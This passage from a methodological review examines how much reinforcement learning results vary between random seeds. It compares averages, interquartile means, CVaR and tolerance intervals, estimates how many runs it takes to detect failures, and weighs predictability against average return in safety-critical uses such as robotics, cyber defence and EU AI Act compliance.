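The 2026 study *Where and What to Reward?* also found close agreement between seeds, though it compared only two. Two runs of the same configuration differed by at most 2.1 points on every test except one, where the gap was 4.0. In the same study, models trained with different rewards scored anywhere from 7.3 to 73.2 on a programming test after one pass through the training data, mostly because some had learned the required answer format sooner. By the fifth pass, their scores were similar. These models differed in more than their seeds, but the result suggests that a run that starts slowly can still catch up.

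These repeated runs therefore don't show the pattern of a few early failures that never recover. But researchers tend to publish the runs that worked, so published results are a biased sample. One collapsed run and a few sets of similar runs also can't show how common failures are.

### Similar scores, different behaviour

Two models can also get the same score in different ways. Zheng and colleagues sorted failures on hard problems into wrong programs, programs that exceeded the time or memory limits, and unreadable answers. With the strictest reward, the share of wrong programs was 49.0% with a standard deviation of 3.3 points between seeds, although the overall success rate varied by only 0.2 points. Some extra noise is expected because the hard problems are only part of the test, but randomness in sampling ten answers to each of about 123 problems should contribute no more than about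 1.4 points. The models therefore seem to have differed in ways that the overall success rate did not show.

Mendi and Bent found a larger difference in a behaviour that matters for oversight. They tested whether a model's written reasoning influences its decision to speak, because if it doesn't, reading that reasoning reveals little about why the model acted. They measured the share of decisions that changed when they replaced the reasoning with meaningless filler of the same length, and the share that changed when they kept only the first half of the real reasoning. The "dependence gap" is the first share minus the second, and a positive gap means that the content of the reasoning helped preserve the decision. In the original model, 40.3% of decisions changed with filler and 27.7% with half the reasoning, a gap of +0.126.

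They then trained the model three times with a reward for correct decisions, changing only the seed. The gaps were +0.046, −0.070 and +0.110. A researcher who saw only the third run would conclude that the trained model relies on its reasoning, and one who saw only the second would conclude the opposite. Both results were statistically significant (p = 0.0000003 and p = 0.0015), but the tests account for chance in the choice of examples and not for variation between training runs with different seeds.

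Three more runs with an added reward for depending on the reasoning gave gaps of +0.080, +0.110 and +0.063. These gaps look more consistent, and their average is 0.056 higher. But the standard error of that difference is about 0.055, so the difference could easily be due to chance. Mendi and Bent conclude that researchers who compare rewards should count training runs, not test examples, as their independent observations.

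Their experiment shows that one run is a poor guide to how a training method affects this behaviour. It doesn't quite prove that runs with equal task scores behaved differently, because they report each seed's dependence gap but not its task score.

Repeated runs of other kinds of fine-tuning can also differ unexpectedly. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes three runs of the same fine-tuning recipe on a 35-billion-parameter model. All three resulting models reasoned in Greek, as intended, and at similar length, but the share of responses without the requested answer line ranged from 3% to 41%.

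### How many repeats would be enough

Three seeds are a common choice here too. *Residual Advantage* (2026) reports three per method, and Verma recommends at least three. But if 23% of runs failed, three runs would still all succeed 46% of the time. At the usual 95% confidence level, three successes are compatible with a failure rate as high as 63%, and a single success is compatible with a rate as high as 95%.

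A researcher would need 12 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure if the true failure rate were 23%, 59 if it were 5%, and 299 if it were 1%. Comparing average scores also takes more runs than most studies have. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* estimates that confirming its largest effect, 6.3 points, would take about 11 seeds per version, and that confirming an effect of 3.2 points would take about 40. The spread of Mendi and Bent's six runs suggests that confirming the difference in dependence gap between their two rewards would take about 23 runs per reward, though six runs give only a rough idea of the spread.

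The repeats must also be new training runs. Verma withdrew a claim that one number format beat another by 6.7 points on a 30-question mathematics test, because the difference became −2.5 points over four seeds. But the table for this correction also gives a spread over four seeds for the starting model before reinforcement learning, so the seeds must have varied the answers during testing. The results show that the test was noisy, but the variation between training runs is still unknown.

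Hundreds of repeat runs would take too much compute for the largest models, but not for smaller ones. Zheng and colleagues list about 608 chip-hours for each run of a 7-billion-parameter model, so 59 such runs would take about 36,000. Their six runs of the 32-billion-parameter model used nearly twice that. Mendi and Bent's runs took only two to three hours each. A failure rate from small models might not hold for large ones, especially as the smaller models in Zheng and colleagues' study varied more. But it would be the first direct estimate of how often this kind of training fails by chance.

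## Judging an algorithm by its typical run or by its worst runs

Researchers usually compare two algorithms by training each a few times and averaging the results. Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, showed that this can mislead. They used TRPO, a forerunner of PPO, to train a simulated cheetah to run, and repeated the training ten times, changing only the random seed. They then split the runs into two groups of five and plotted each group's average. The two curves looked as if they came from different algorithms, and the difference between them was statistically significant (p = 0.0016).

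Ten runs can be split into two groups of five in 126 ways, some more lopsided than others, so this experiment shows what can happen with five runs but not how often. Failed runs alone could make lopsided results common. Suppose an agent scores 960 in 80% of its runs and 50 in the rest. Two groups of five such runs will contain different numbers of failures 68% of the time, and each extra failure lowers a group's average by 182 points.

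Five runs was a lot at the time. *How Many Random Seeds?* (Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer, 2018) points out that every deep reinforcement learning paper Henderson and colleagues reviewed, including their own, used five seeds or fewer. Some researchers also reported only their best few runs.

Researchers can treat the differences between runs as noise that makes it hard to tell which algorithm is better, or as a property of the algorithm that its users need to know about. These two views lead them to use different statistics.

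### Comparing algorithms with only a few runs

Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) note in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* that training an agent five times on each of about 50 Atari games can take more than 1,000 days on one graphics chip. Most researchers can't do more runs, so they need a way to compare algorithms fairly with three to ten runs per task.

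Agarwal and colleagues trained several algorithms 100 times on each of 26 Atari games to find out how much luck affected published comparisons. Each agent had only 100,000 steps, or two to three hours of play. The team scaled the scores so that random play earned 0 and an average human earned 1. Researchers who used this test usually averaged the runs on each game and reported the median across games. Agarwal and colleagues repeatedly drew small sets of runs from the 100 to see how much that median varied between sets.

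The median score changed a great deal and was also biased. For an algorithm called SPR, the expected median with five runs differed by 0.03 from the value with 100 runs, while SPR's advantage over one rival was only about 0.08. Another test compared SPR with a copy of itself whose scores had been artificially raised. Using the median, reliably detecting a 25% improvement required 25 runs, and detecting a 10% improvement required 100.

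"Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice" recommends pooling the scores from every run on every task and reporting their interquartile mean (IQM) instead of the median or mean. With 26 games and five runs per game, there are 130 scores, and the IQM is the average of the middle 65. The median depends on only the one or two games in the middle, so it would not change even if nearly half the games had scores of zero. A few huge scores on one game can dominate the mean. For the algorithm SPR, the expected IQM with three runs differed by only 0.006 from its value with 100 runs, compared with 0.05 for the median.

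Agarwal and colleagues also want researchers to report an interval instead of a single number. They calculate it with a stratified bootstrap. A computer randomly draws as many runs from each task as there were originally, with repeats allowed, then calculates the IQM of all the drawn runs. It does this thousands of times, and the middle 95% of the results form the interval. Because the method pools many tasks, it works well with about ten runs per task. An interval for the average score on a single game requires at least 20 to 30 runs.

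Many published claims of progress looked doubtful when reanalyzed with these methods. On six tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, most algorithms did not consistently rank above the ones they had reportedly beaten. On Procgen, a collection of 16 games, several claimed improvements had only a 50–70% chance of showing up on a randomly chosen game.

They also criticize another common practice, reporting the best of several runs. Someone who trains an agent ten times and keeps the best result is using a different algorithm, one that includes the ten trainings and the selection. Evaluating that algorithm ten times would take 100 runs.

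None of this requires researchers to hide bad runs. Agarwal and colleagues recommend publishing a performance profile next to the IQM. This is a curve that gives, for every possible score τ, the share of runs that did better:

F(τ) = (number of runs with a score above τ) / (number of runs)

If a tenth of the runs fail, the curve drops to 90% at a very low score. Agarwal and colleagues note that a profile for a single task can measure an algorithm's reliability. Tanaka and Mahmood object that this requires a separate plot for every task, which is laborious with dozens of tasks.

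Another of their measures, the optimality gap, also accounts for every bad run. It is the average amount by which runs fall short of a target score, with runs above the target counted as having a shortfall of zero.

### Measuring the worst runs

Chan and colleagues argue that reliability needs its own measures. They distinguish three kinds of variation and, for each, measure dispersion (the width of the distribution) and risk (how bad its lower end is).

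| Where results vary | Dispersion | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Within a training run | Interquartile range of the changes in score | CVaR of sudden drops, and of drops from the highest score so far |
| Between training runs | Interquartile range across runs | CVaR of the runs' final scores |
| Between rollouts of a finished policy | Interquartile range across rollouts | CVaR of the rollouts' returns |

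The interquartile range is the distance from the 25th percentile to the 75th. Conditional value at risk (CVaR), a measure from finance, is the average of the worst results:

CVaR_α(X) = E[X | X ≤ VaR_α(X)]

Here X is the score, α is the fraction of results that count as the worst, and VaR_α(X) is the score at the top of that fraction. With α = 0.2, CVaR is the average of the worst fifth of the scores. Failed runs show up most directly in the CVaR of the final scores, which Chan and colleagues call "risk across runs".

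They trained five algorithms 30 times on each of several simulated control tasks, for two million steps per run. They then tested the final policy from every run in 30 rollouts. They ranked the algorithms on each task and averaged the ranks, because the tasks are scored differently.

During training, SAC and TD3, another actor-critic algorithm, had the best median performance. Their medians were similar, but SAC did better on every reliability measure. After training, both ranked relatively poorly on reliability.

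The measures after training compare rollouts of the same finished policy, not separate training runs, so that last result isn't evidence that SAC and TD3 often fail to learn. An algorithm could produce a good policy every time it is trained and still rank badly on these measures. Average ranks also leave out the size of the differences, so a low-ranked algorithm may be only slightly less reliable than the others.

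Chan and colleagues found a similar split on 60 Atari games. Rainbow had a significantly better median than IQN, another descendant of DQN, but IQN scored better on many of the reliability measures. They had only five runs per game, so the worst fifth of the final scores for each game came from a single run.

Patterson and colleagues suggest a different way to describe the spread, called a tolerance interval. A 90% tolerance interval is a range meant to contain at least 90% of all the runs an algorithm could produce, including future ones. To calculate it, a researcher finds the 5th and 95th percentiles of the runs so far and then widens the range to allow for having seen only a sample. *On Prediction and Tolerance Intervals for Dynamic Treatment Regimes* (2017) gives the formal definition. With 95% confidence and a share β of runs to cover, the lower limit l and upper limit u must satisfy

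P[F(u) − F(l) ≥ β] ≥ 0.95

where F(x) is the share of all possible runs that score x or less.

Unlike a confidence interval for an average, a tolerance interval approaches the true spread of performance as runs accumulate. Its lower limit is also useful for judging the worst runs. *Understanding the effect of varying amounts of replay per step* (2023) compares agents that replayed different amounts of past experience at each step. With more replay, the tolerance interval was narrower and its lower limit higher, so the worst runs had improved.

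But tolerance intervals need a lot of data. The widest one available without assumptions about the shape of the distribution stretches from the lowest run to the highest. The chance that this range covers at least a share β of all possible runs is

1 − nβⁿ⁻¹ + (n − 1)βⁿ

where n is the number of runs. For β = 0.9, this is only 26% with ten runs and does not reach 95% until there are 46. Patterson and colleagues used 50 runs in their example. Tanaka and Mahmood find the correction for sample size hard to interpret and prefer their plain percentile range, IPR-90.

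### Ten runs under every measure

A made-up example shows how much the choice of measure matters. Out of a possible 1,000 points, Agent A scores 960 in eight runs and 50 in the other two, while Agent B scores 900 in all ten.

| Measure | Agent A | Agent B | Better agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 778 | 900 | B |
| Median | 960 | 900 | A |
| IQM | 960 | 900 | A |
| Standard deviation | 384 | 0 | B |
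| Interquartile range | 0 | 0 | Tie |
| IPR-90 | 91% | 0% | B |
| CVaR of the worst fifth | 50 | 900 | B |
| Average shortfall from a target of 900 | 170 | 0 | B |
| Share of runs above 500 | 80% | 100% | B |
| Lowest to highest run | 50 to 960 | 900 to 900 | B |

The interquartile range is zero for both agents, although agent A failed twice. Chan and colleagues use this range to measure dispersion because it is not sensitive to a few extreme results, so they need CVaR as a separate measure of the worst runs.

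A confidence interval does not describe A well either. The usual formula puts A's true mean between 504 and 1,052 with 95% confidence, although no run can score more than 1,000. The formula assumes roughly bell-shaped results, but A's scores fall into two clusters.

How much the measures disagree depends on how often A fails. Suppose A always scores either 960 or 50, and we know its exact failure rate. A has the higher mean as long as it fails in less than 6.6% of runs, but it has the higher CVaR for the worst fifth of runs only if it fails in less than 1.3%. It has the higher IQM until the failure rate reaches about 28%, and the higher median until it reaches 50%. A researcher who chooses between A and B by IQM will therefore accept a failure rate about four times as high as a researcher who chooses by the mean.

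### What dropping the bottom quarter does

On a single task, the interquartile mean (IQM) leaves out the lowest 25% of runs. If fewer than a quarter of runs fail, it leaves out every failure, so its value is the same whether the failed runs scored 50 or minus a million. The interquartile range has the same limitation, since it starts at the 25th percentile.

By the estimates given earlier, nine or ten of the original walking agent's 40 runs in Bjorck and colleagues' study did badly. The IQM would drop the ten lowest runs, so it would be about 962 for the original agent and about 964 for the repaired one. A researcher who looked only at the IQM for this task would conclude that the repair did almost nothing, when it had apparently removed the failures.

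The IQM is more sensitive to failures when it pools several tasks. Suppose an agent's normal scores on four tasks are 200, 400, 800 and 960, with ten runs on each. If no run fails, the IQM drops all the scores of 200 and 960 and is 600. If two runs on every task score zero instead, those eight zeros take up most of the bottom quarter, so most of the remaining scores of 200 are now included and the IQM falls to 460. The mean falls by a similar proportion, from 590 to 472. However, an agent that never fails but is mediocre at everything could also have an IQM of 460, so readers cannot tell from the IQM alone whether any runs failed.

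The IQM was designed for pooling results across many tasks. Patterson and colleagues, who checked this with its designers, think it makes good sense for that purpose. Some Atari games are trivially easy and others are nearly impossible, and scores from both kinds can distort an average while giving researchers little evidence about which algorithm is better.

Dropping extreme results also helps when runs are scarce. An agent that fails in 20% of runs has a 33% chance of no failures in five runs, a 41% chance of one, and a 26% chance of two or more. Its mean would be 960 with no failures and 778 with one, even though the agent is the same. The IQM would be 960 in both cases, so someone who wants to know whether a new algorithm improves ordinary runs has good reason to prefer it.

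An algorithm's failed runs are evidence of how reliable it is. Patterson and colleagues found rare but catastrophic failures of DQN in nearly every environment they tried. In Lunar Lander, where the agent has to land a spacecraft, some agents flew away and collected enormous penalties until the episode was cut off. They argue that dropping these runs ignores the algorithm's shortcomings. They point out that researchers who test rats in mazes often exclude animals that perform badly, but biologists have identified genes that explain some of the poor performance. Reinforcement learning researchers have no comparable reason to exclude a run.

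A wide confidence interval around the IQM can alert researchers to failures, but the interval narrows as they add runs, even if the failure rate stays the same. For Agent A's ten runs, the 95% bootstrap interval is 505 to 960, because some of the random redraws contain more than two failures. With 100 runs and the same failure rate, the interval is 905 to 960. With 1,000 runs, both ends of the interval are 960, although a fifth of the runs still fail.

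Measures of the worst runs have a weakness too, because they can depend on details of the experiment. Patterson and colleagues trained an agent on Mountain Car, in which a weak car must rock back and forth to get out of a valley, and changed only the maximum length of an episode. The agent loses a point at every step, so an agent that never gets out scores −200 with a limit of 200 steps and −10,000 with a limit of 10,000. The shorter limit made the agent look better on average and much less variable. A CVaR calculated with the shorter limit would look reassuring for the same reason.

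### How many runs it takes to see a failure

No statistic can reveal a failure that did not occur in the sample. If an algorithm fails at rate p, the probability that n independent runs include no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. The table extends the earlier calculations of this probability to more failure rates and sample sizes.

| True failure rate | No failures in 3 runs | No failures in 5 runs | No failures in 10 runs | No failures in 30 runs | Runs for a 95% chance of at least one failure |
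|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 97% | 95% | 90% | 74% | 299 |
| 5% | 86% | 77% | 60% | 21% | 59 |
| 10% | 73% | 59% | 35% | 4% | 29 |
| 20% | 51% | 33% | 11% | 0.1% | 14 |

With five runs, a researcher has a one-in-three chance of missing a problem that affects a fifth of runs. If all five runs are good, bootstrapping cannot reveal the problem, because it only resamples those same runs.

Researchers can also use 59 runs to set a lower limit on performance. There is a 95% chance that at least 95% of future runs will match or beat the lowest score among the 59. This one-sided tolerance limit is often more useful than a two-sided one, because few people are concerned about unusually high scores.

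Seeing a failure is also much easier than measuring how often failures happen. Agent A failed in two runs out of ten, which is compatible with a true failure rate from 3% to 56%. One failure in 59 runs is compatible with a rate from 0.04% to 9%. A researcher would need around 250 runs to estimate a rate of about 20% to within five percentage points.

CVaR needs many runs because it averages only the worst ones. Of 30 runs, the worst fifth contains six, but the worst 5% contains only one or two. This is the best practical argument for the IQM. With five runs per task, the IQM can support a reasonable comparison across many tasks, while a CVaR for each task is little more than the score of the worst run.

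More runs can take a lot of computing time. Judging by the times that Agarwal and colleagues report, running a single algorithm 59 times on each of their 26 games would take one graphics chip about 200 to 300 days. Patterson and colleagues reply that researchers who cannot do enough runs on Atari should choose a different experiment, just as a laboratory that can afford only one rat should not do an experiment that needs many.

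### Three seeds against twenty

Faster simulators have made larger samples practical for some tasks. In *CRAX*, Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) built eight tasks whose simulation runs entirely on a graphics chip. In each task, an agent must earn reward while keeping a separate penalty, such as one for touching hazards, below a limit. The team trained seven algorithms designed for such limits, plus ordinary PPO, with 20 seeds on the easiest version of every task.

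They then measured how the 95% confidence interval for the average final score changed as they added seeds. On average, the interval was about ±90% of the mean with two seeds, ±40% with three and ±22% with five. With three seeds, the intervals for different algorithms overlapped during most of training, so it was unclear which was better.

A narrow interval from three seeds could also be wrong. On two tasks, reaching a target with a robot arm and pushing a block, the interval was narrower with three seeds than with 20. The first three runs happened to agree, and a researcher could not have known from them that the next 17 would disagree.

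On the hardest tasks, the interval was still about 30% of the mean with 20 seeds, because agents occasionally failed to learn anything useful. Tomilin and colleagues report roughly the same figure for three difficult tasks with ten seeds. If the spread between runs had stayed the same, doubling the number of seeds should have narrowed the interval by about a third. One likely reason it did not is that the later runs included failures that were rare or absent in the first ten.

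Tomilin and colleagues used ten seeds for their main experiments because going beyond five narrowed the interval only slowly. Ten is a sensible number for comparing averages, but if an algorithm fails in 10% of its runs, ten seeds would include no failures about a third of the time. Such failures matter in a test of safety, and the summary can hide them even when they occur, because it counts the tasks on which an algorithm kept its average cost below 25, not the share of runs that stayed below it. If nine runs had a cost of 10 and one had a cost of 150, the average would be 24, and the algorithm would pass.

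Their simulator is fast enough to allow many more runs. One PPO run of 500 million steps on the arm task took about 13 minutes on a single graphics chip, so 59 runs would take about 13 hours. For tasks like this, computing time is no longer a good reason to leave the failure rate unknown.

### Which measure answers which question

| Question | Suitable measure |
|---|---|
| Which algorithm usually does better across many tasks? | IQM with a bootstrap interval |
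| What score should someone expect on average from one new run? | Mean |
| How often does training fail? | Share of runs below a stated score, with its margin of error |
| How bad are the worst runs? | CVaR of final scores across runs |
| What range will most future runs fall into? | Tolerance interval |
| How much does one finished policy vary from trial to trial? | Interquartile range and CVaR across rollouts |

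The failure rate and CVaR work best together. A CVaR of 500 for the worst fifth could mean that all those runs scored 500, or that half scored 950 and half scored 50. Only the second case looks like a problem of failed runs.

Researchers can calculate the measures for training runs from the same list of final scores, and Agarwal and colleagues urge them to publish the results of every run. Publishing them would settle much of the argument about reporting, but someone choosing between Agent A and Agent B would still have to decide how much a failed run matters. That depends on whether they can discard it or have to accept its consequences.

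## The case for putting predictability before average return

Several researchers give reasons why, in safety-critical work, the chance of failure should count before average return does. Put together, their reasons make an argument with two premises and a conclusion:

1. Good agents elsewhere do not make up for the harm that a bad agent does.
2. Whoever deploys an agent gets the result of one training run, or a few, and not the average of many.
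3. A developer should therefore rule out algorithms that fail too often or too badly before comparing the average returns of the rest.

In *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning*, García and Fernández (2015) point out that maximizing average return does not rule out rare but very large losses. One of their examples is a robot helicopter learning to fly, which cannot recover on its own after a crash. They were mostly writing about chance in the environment, where even the best policy sometimes has bad luck, so applying their point to training runs extends it. The extension seems fair because a crash is just as harmful to people below whether it was caused by a random seed or a gust of wind.

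Tanaka and Mahmood compare a single training run to a lottery. They argue that the stakes are higher for an agent that learns while in use than for a supervised network, which usually trains offline, where a bad result does little harm. Chan and colleagues likewise warn that unpredictable performance during learning can be "costly or even dangerous" in real applications.

Bjorck and colleagues come close to arguing that predictability should come before average return. They call low-variance agents an important goal, partly because safety and predictability can be critical in uses such as medical testing and autonomous vehicles. But they do not propose giving up average return, since their fixes raised it while reducing variance. The idea of putting a safety limit first comes from García and Fernández, who describe methods that maximize return only among policies that meet the limit.

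### Fifty sites, fifty training runs

Suppose Algorithm A scores 1,000 in 90% of its runs and 0 in the rest, while Algorithm B always scores 850. A has the higher mean, at 900. Now suppose several sites each train their own agent, have to use the agent they get, and need it to score at least 800.

| Number of sites | Chance that A meets the requirement everywhere | Chance that B does |
|---|---|---|
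| 1 | 90% | 100% |
| 5 | 59% | 100% |
| 10 | 35% | 100% |
| 50 | 0.5% | 100% |

The last figure for A is 0.9⁵⁰. With 50 sites, A will fail at about five on average. Similarly, if one site uses A to retrain its agent every week for a year, the chance that all 52 runs succeed is about 0.4%.

The result depends heavily on the requirement. If only 45 of the 50 sites had to succeed, A would meet the requirement 62% of the time. B's predictability helps only because its score of 850 is high enough. If every site needed a score of 900, B would fail everywhere and A would still succeed at about 45 sites.

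Someone who prefers averages can reply that the scores are wrong. If a failed agent injures people, its score should be far below 0, and the mean will then reflect the injury. In this example, B has the higher mean if a failed run of A scores below −500. This is a good reply when the designer can put harms and benefits on one scale, but it will not persuade someone who believes that shorter waiting times at one hospital cannot make up for an injury at another.

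Optimizing average return also makes reward functions hard to write, because designers must decide how much each outcome counts against the others. In *Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence*, Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis (2026) object that the usual rewards for agents that protect computer networks set potentially arbitrary trade-offs between the state of the network and the defender's actions. A designer who cannot say how many restarted computers are as bad as one stolen password may still be able to say which outcomes are unacceptable.

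### Where a developer has to live with the run

The premises hold most clearly when an agent learns on a physical system. In *A Survey on Reproducibility by Evaluating Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Lynnerup, Nolling and colleagues trained agents on a real industrial robot arm that had to move its tip to target points in a plane. They tested five settings of TRPO and five of PPO, running each setting ten times. This took about 300 hours of robot time, or three hours per run.

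One PPO run failed, and the researchers never found out why. They assumed it was an outlier and left it out of their statistics. With that run excluded, its setting had the narrowest confidence interval of the five PPO settings, so the only setting with a reported failure looked the most dependable. Leaving the run out might be defensible in a comparison of algorithms, but a workshop with one robot arm that got this run would have had a failed controller.

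The hardware also added variation. When Lynnerup and colleagues repeated one TRPO setting ten times with the same seed, the first seven learning curves stayed close together and the last three drifted away. In a simulator with the same control software, all ten stayed close, and the team suspected a physical cause. No one was hurt, because the task was only to reach for a point in the air, but the results confirm that runs also fail outside simulation.

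Even a training run that eventually succeeds can cause harm during training. García and Fernández note that some methods learn which situations are dangerous only by getting into them repeatedly, so a helicopter would have to crash repeatedly to learn what to avoid.

Average return across training runs is also less useful when each site has to train its own agent. Cyber defence is a plausible example, although the evidence so far comes from simulation. In the experiments of Bates and colleagues, the agent's inputs describe one network, and its actions apply to particular machines on it. An organization with a different network would have to train its own agent, unless researchers build agents that transfer between networks.

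Bates and colleagues trained 25 agents for each type of reward. The sparse reward gave a point for every step in which no machine was compromised, while the dense reward took away a point for every compromised machine. The researchers counted how many machines an attacker controlled, including those it held only briefly within a step. Their largest network had 50 machines in a line.

When the attacker always moved first, all 25 agents with the sparse reward learned the best possible defence, and none of those with the dense reward did. When the defender always moved first, 23 of the 25 sparse-reward agents learned a perfect defence, but the 25 agents averaged 1.36 compromised machines. If the 23 perfect agents lost no machines, the other two must have averaged about 17 each (1.36 × 25 ÷ 2). Although a 92% success rate is excellent for a research team, an organization that trained one agent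 would have had roughly a one-in-twelve chance of getting a defender that gave up a third of its network.

The results were far worse when the order of moves was random, which Bates and colleagues consider the most realistic setting. They also tried a reward that added a point for a clean network and subtracted one for a fully compromised network. This reward did better than the others. Its best agent lost an average of 0.94 machines, but the average agent lost 18. Someone who read only about the best agent would expect far too much from a single run.

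Cyber defence may need regular retraining as well, because real attackers adapt, whereas the simulated ones followed a fixed strategy. If a defender has to retrain each time attackers change strategy, any of those retraining runs could fail and leave a previously safe network exposed. A medical device that relearned its settings as each patient's condition changed would carry the same risk.

### Maximizing return under a failure limit

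A designer who accepts the argument can write it down as a constraint. García and Fernández describe one that fits well:

P(E(R) ≥ α) ≥ 1 − ε

Here E(R) is the average return of a policy, α is the lowest acceptable value, and ε is the highest chance of falling below α that the designer will tolerate. For failed runs, E(R) is uncertain because nobody knows in advance which policy a run will produce. The designer discards every algorithm that breaks the constraint and picks the one with the highest mean from the rest.

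With α = 800 and ε = 5%, Algorithm A is excluded and B is chosen. With ε = 10%, A is allowed and is chosen for its higher mean. García and Fernández list the choice of threshold as a main drawback of constrained methods, because a bad choice makes the limit too loose or too strict.

The number of sites can help set ε. For a 95% chance that all 50 sites succeed, each run may fail with a probability of at most about 0.1%. Showing with 95% confidence that an algorithm is this reliable would take about 2,900 successful runs in a row. At three hours per run, as on the robot arm, that is about a year of continuous training, so a designer may be unable to show that a physical system meets such a strict limit.

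Constrained learning has worked outside the laboratory. García and Fernández cite a tax-collection system at the New York State Department of Taxation and Finance that learned under legal, business and resource constraints. Those constraints limited what the system could do, but they did not limit how often its training could fail.

### Training for the worst episodes

Other methods build caution into the objective itself. The simplest subtracts a penalty for variance from the average return:

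maximize E(R) − β Var(R)

where β sets how much the designer dislikes variation. García and Fernández criticize variance as a measure of risk because it treats good surprises like bad ones and can understate rare disasters. An algorithm that scored 850 in 90% of runs and 1,000 in the rest would have more variance than Algorithm B, although it would never do worse.

An objective based on conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average of the worst results, avoids this fault. It rewards the agent for improving its worst episodes and doesn't depend on how good the best ones are. But as Chan and colleagues note, researchers in safe reinforcement learning usually apply CVaR to episode returns within a single run.

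Suppose that each successful run of Algorithm A produces a policy that scores 1,000 in every episode, and each failed run produces one that scores 0 in every episode. Within any single run, the worst episodes score the same as the average, so an objective based on CVaR adds nothing to ordinary training, and the failure rate may stay at 10%. A new objective also would not by itself get a saturated actor learning again.

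The usual choice is practical because an agent can learn from the worst of thousands of episodes in its own training run, but it has no access to the runs that other seeds would have produced. To improve the worst runs, a designer has to train many times with different networks or settings and keep the version that fails least. Bjorck and colleagues did essentially this when they compared their ten repairs.

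Starting with better than random weights may also help. García and Fernández describe a winning entry in a 2009 helicopter-control competition whose starting population included networks that copied error-free teachers. They add that a good start cannot by itself prevent accidents, because the agent still has to explore to improve.

### Accepting an update only if it passes a test

An agent already in service has a working policy, and a cautious designer can refuse to replace it without evidence that the new one is better. Tessler, Merlis and Mannor (2019), in *Stabilizing Deep Reinforcement Learning with Conservative Updates*, added such a rule to the TD3 algorithm. Every 10,000 or 50,000 steps, depending on the task, they ran the current policy and the candidate for ten episodes each and calculated

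t = (m₁ − m₀) / √(s₁²/10 + s₀²/10)

where m₁ and s₁ are the mean and standard deviation of the candidate's returns, and m₀ and s₀ are those of the current policy. The candidate took over only if t was large enough to give roughly 80% to 90% confidence that it was better.

For example, suppose the current policy averages 900 and the candidate 940, both with a standard deviation of 100. Then t is about 0.89, which corresponds to 81% confidence, so the candidate would pass at the 80% level but not at 90%.

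Ordinary TD3 could balance a pendulum perfectly at one test and do very badly at the next. With the rule, it was much less likely to lose a good policy once it had found one, and its average performance by the end of training was also higher. Tessler and colleagues used five seeds per task and chose to study stability within each run, not differences between runs. Their rule cannot help a run that never learns, because it has no good policy to protect and may never produce a better candidate. The rule is more useful for retraining a system already in service, where the old policy can stay in place.

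A candidate that causes an accident in 1% of episodes will get through a ten-episode test without one about 90% of the time. Running the test is also risky. The risk may be acceptable on a robot arm behind a fence, but with a patient it may be the one the rule was supposed to prevent. Researchers on safe policy improvement often try to judge the new policy from data collected by the old one instead. Tessler and colleagues chose direct tests partly because such estimates remained an unsolved problem for complex tasks.

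### What European law asks for

Consistency is also becoming a legal requirement. *Article 15* of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and to "perform consistently in those respects throughout their lifecycle". It applies from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to the regulated products under Annex I, such as machinery. The Act's *Recital 74* adds that the appropriate level depends on the system's purpose and the state of the art.

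This wording concerns how a system performs, and it doesn't require a developer to show that a second training run would give the same result. A company that trains ten agents, keeps one and sells copies of it could have a consistent product even if the other nine failed. But if a system's lifecycle includes monthly retraining, a failed run in the third month would presumably count as inconsistent performance. Regulators or courts may read the text differently.

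Providers must also declare their system's accuracy, and how they measured it, in the instructions for use, according to the European Commission's *Article 15* page. An average will not help customers much if each one trains a separate agent. Algorithm A's mean of 900, for example, does not describe any agent a customer could receive.

### What caution costs

The main objection is that avoiding rare failures can mean giving up a lot of ordinary benefit. In the example with 50 sites, choosing B over A gains 850 points at each of the five or so sites where A would have failed but loses 150 points at each of the other 45, so the total is 2,500 points lower. If the points stand for patients treated, and a failed agent merely treats nobody, choosing B leaves more people untreated for the sake of reliability. The case for predictability is much weaker there than where failed agents injure people.

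Some methods choose the policy with the best worst case, however unlikely that case is, which can make them too cautious. García and Fernández report that one such method, tested in a simulated world with a cliff, was so pessimistic that it could do more harm than good. A milder version ignores outcomes less likely than a chosen threshold. The risk of excessive caution is another reason to set a limit on failures rather than demand the best possible worst case.

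Sometimes a much safer policy gives up almost no average return. García and Fernández reproduce an example in which one policy has an average return about one point higher than another, roughly 311 against 310. In the worst case, the first gets about 44 and the second still gets 310, so few people would choose the first for one extra point on average.

For training algorithms, how much average return is lost by favoring predictability depends on why runs fail. Removing Algorithm A's failures would raise its mean by 100 points, so a repair that did this would not lower the mean unless it reduced the returns of successful runs by more than about 100 points. Choosing the more predictable of two existing algorithms can also sacrifice little average return. At the end of training in Tanaka and Mahmood's comparison, TD-MPC averaged 48.1% of the maximum score and TD-MPC2 averaged 48.7%, but TD-MPC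 had the higher 5th percentile, at 41.6% against 38.7%. A cautious user who chose TD-MPC would give up 0.6 percentage points on average to gain 2.9 at the 5th percentile.

The choice is harder in the cyber-defence experiments, where Bates and colleagues also trained agents in MiniCAGE, a simulated company network with 13 machines. Lower numbers are better in every column.

| Reward | Compromised machines, average | Compromised machines, worst 5% of test episodes | Spread between training runs |
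|---|---|---|---|
| Point for a clean network | 1.29 | 3.11 | 0.46 |
| Penalty if the key server is hit | 2.77 | 3.64 | 0.19 |
| Both of the above | 1.35 | 2.93 | 0.47 |
| Standard dense reward | 1.41 | 2.02 | 0.31 |

(The spread is an interquartile range on a normalized scale.)

The agents that learned only from the penalty were the most consistent from run to run but the worst defenders. A user who cared only about predictability would pick them and lose twice as many machines as necessary.

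Choosing between the clean-network reward and the standard one involves a tradeoff. Under the standard reward, the attacker held 0.12 more machines on average but about one fewer in the worst episodes. The standard reward also protected the key server better, with 0.03 successful attacks per episode against 0.28. But agents trained on it let the attacker take full control of machines in the company's main office network about 22 times per episode, compared with 1.3 times for agents trained on the clean-network reward. A network's owner has to decide which of these failures they most need to prevent before deciding how much average performance to give up for safety.

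## The case that testing the finished policy is enough

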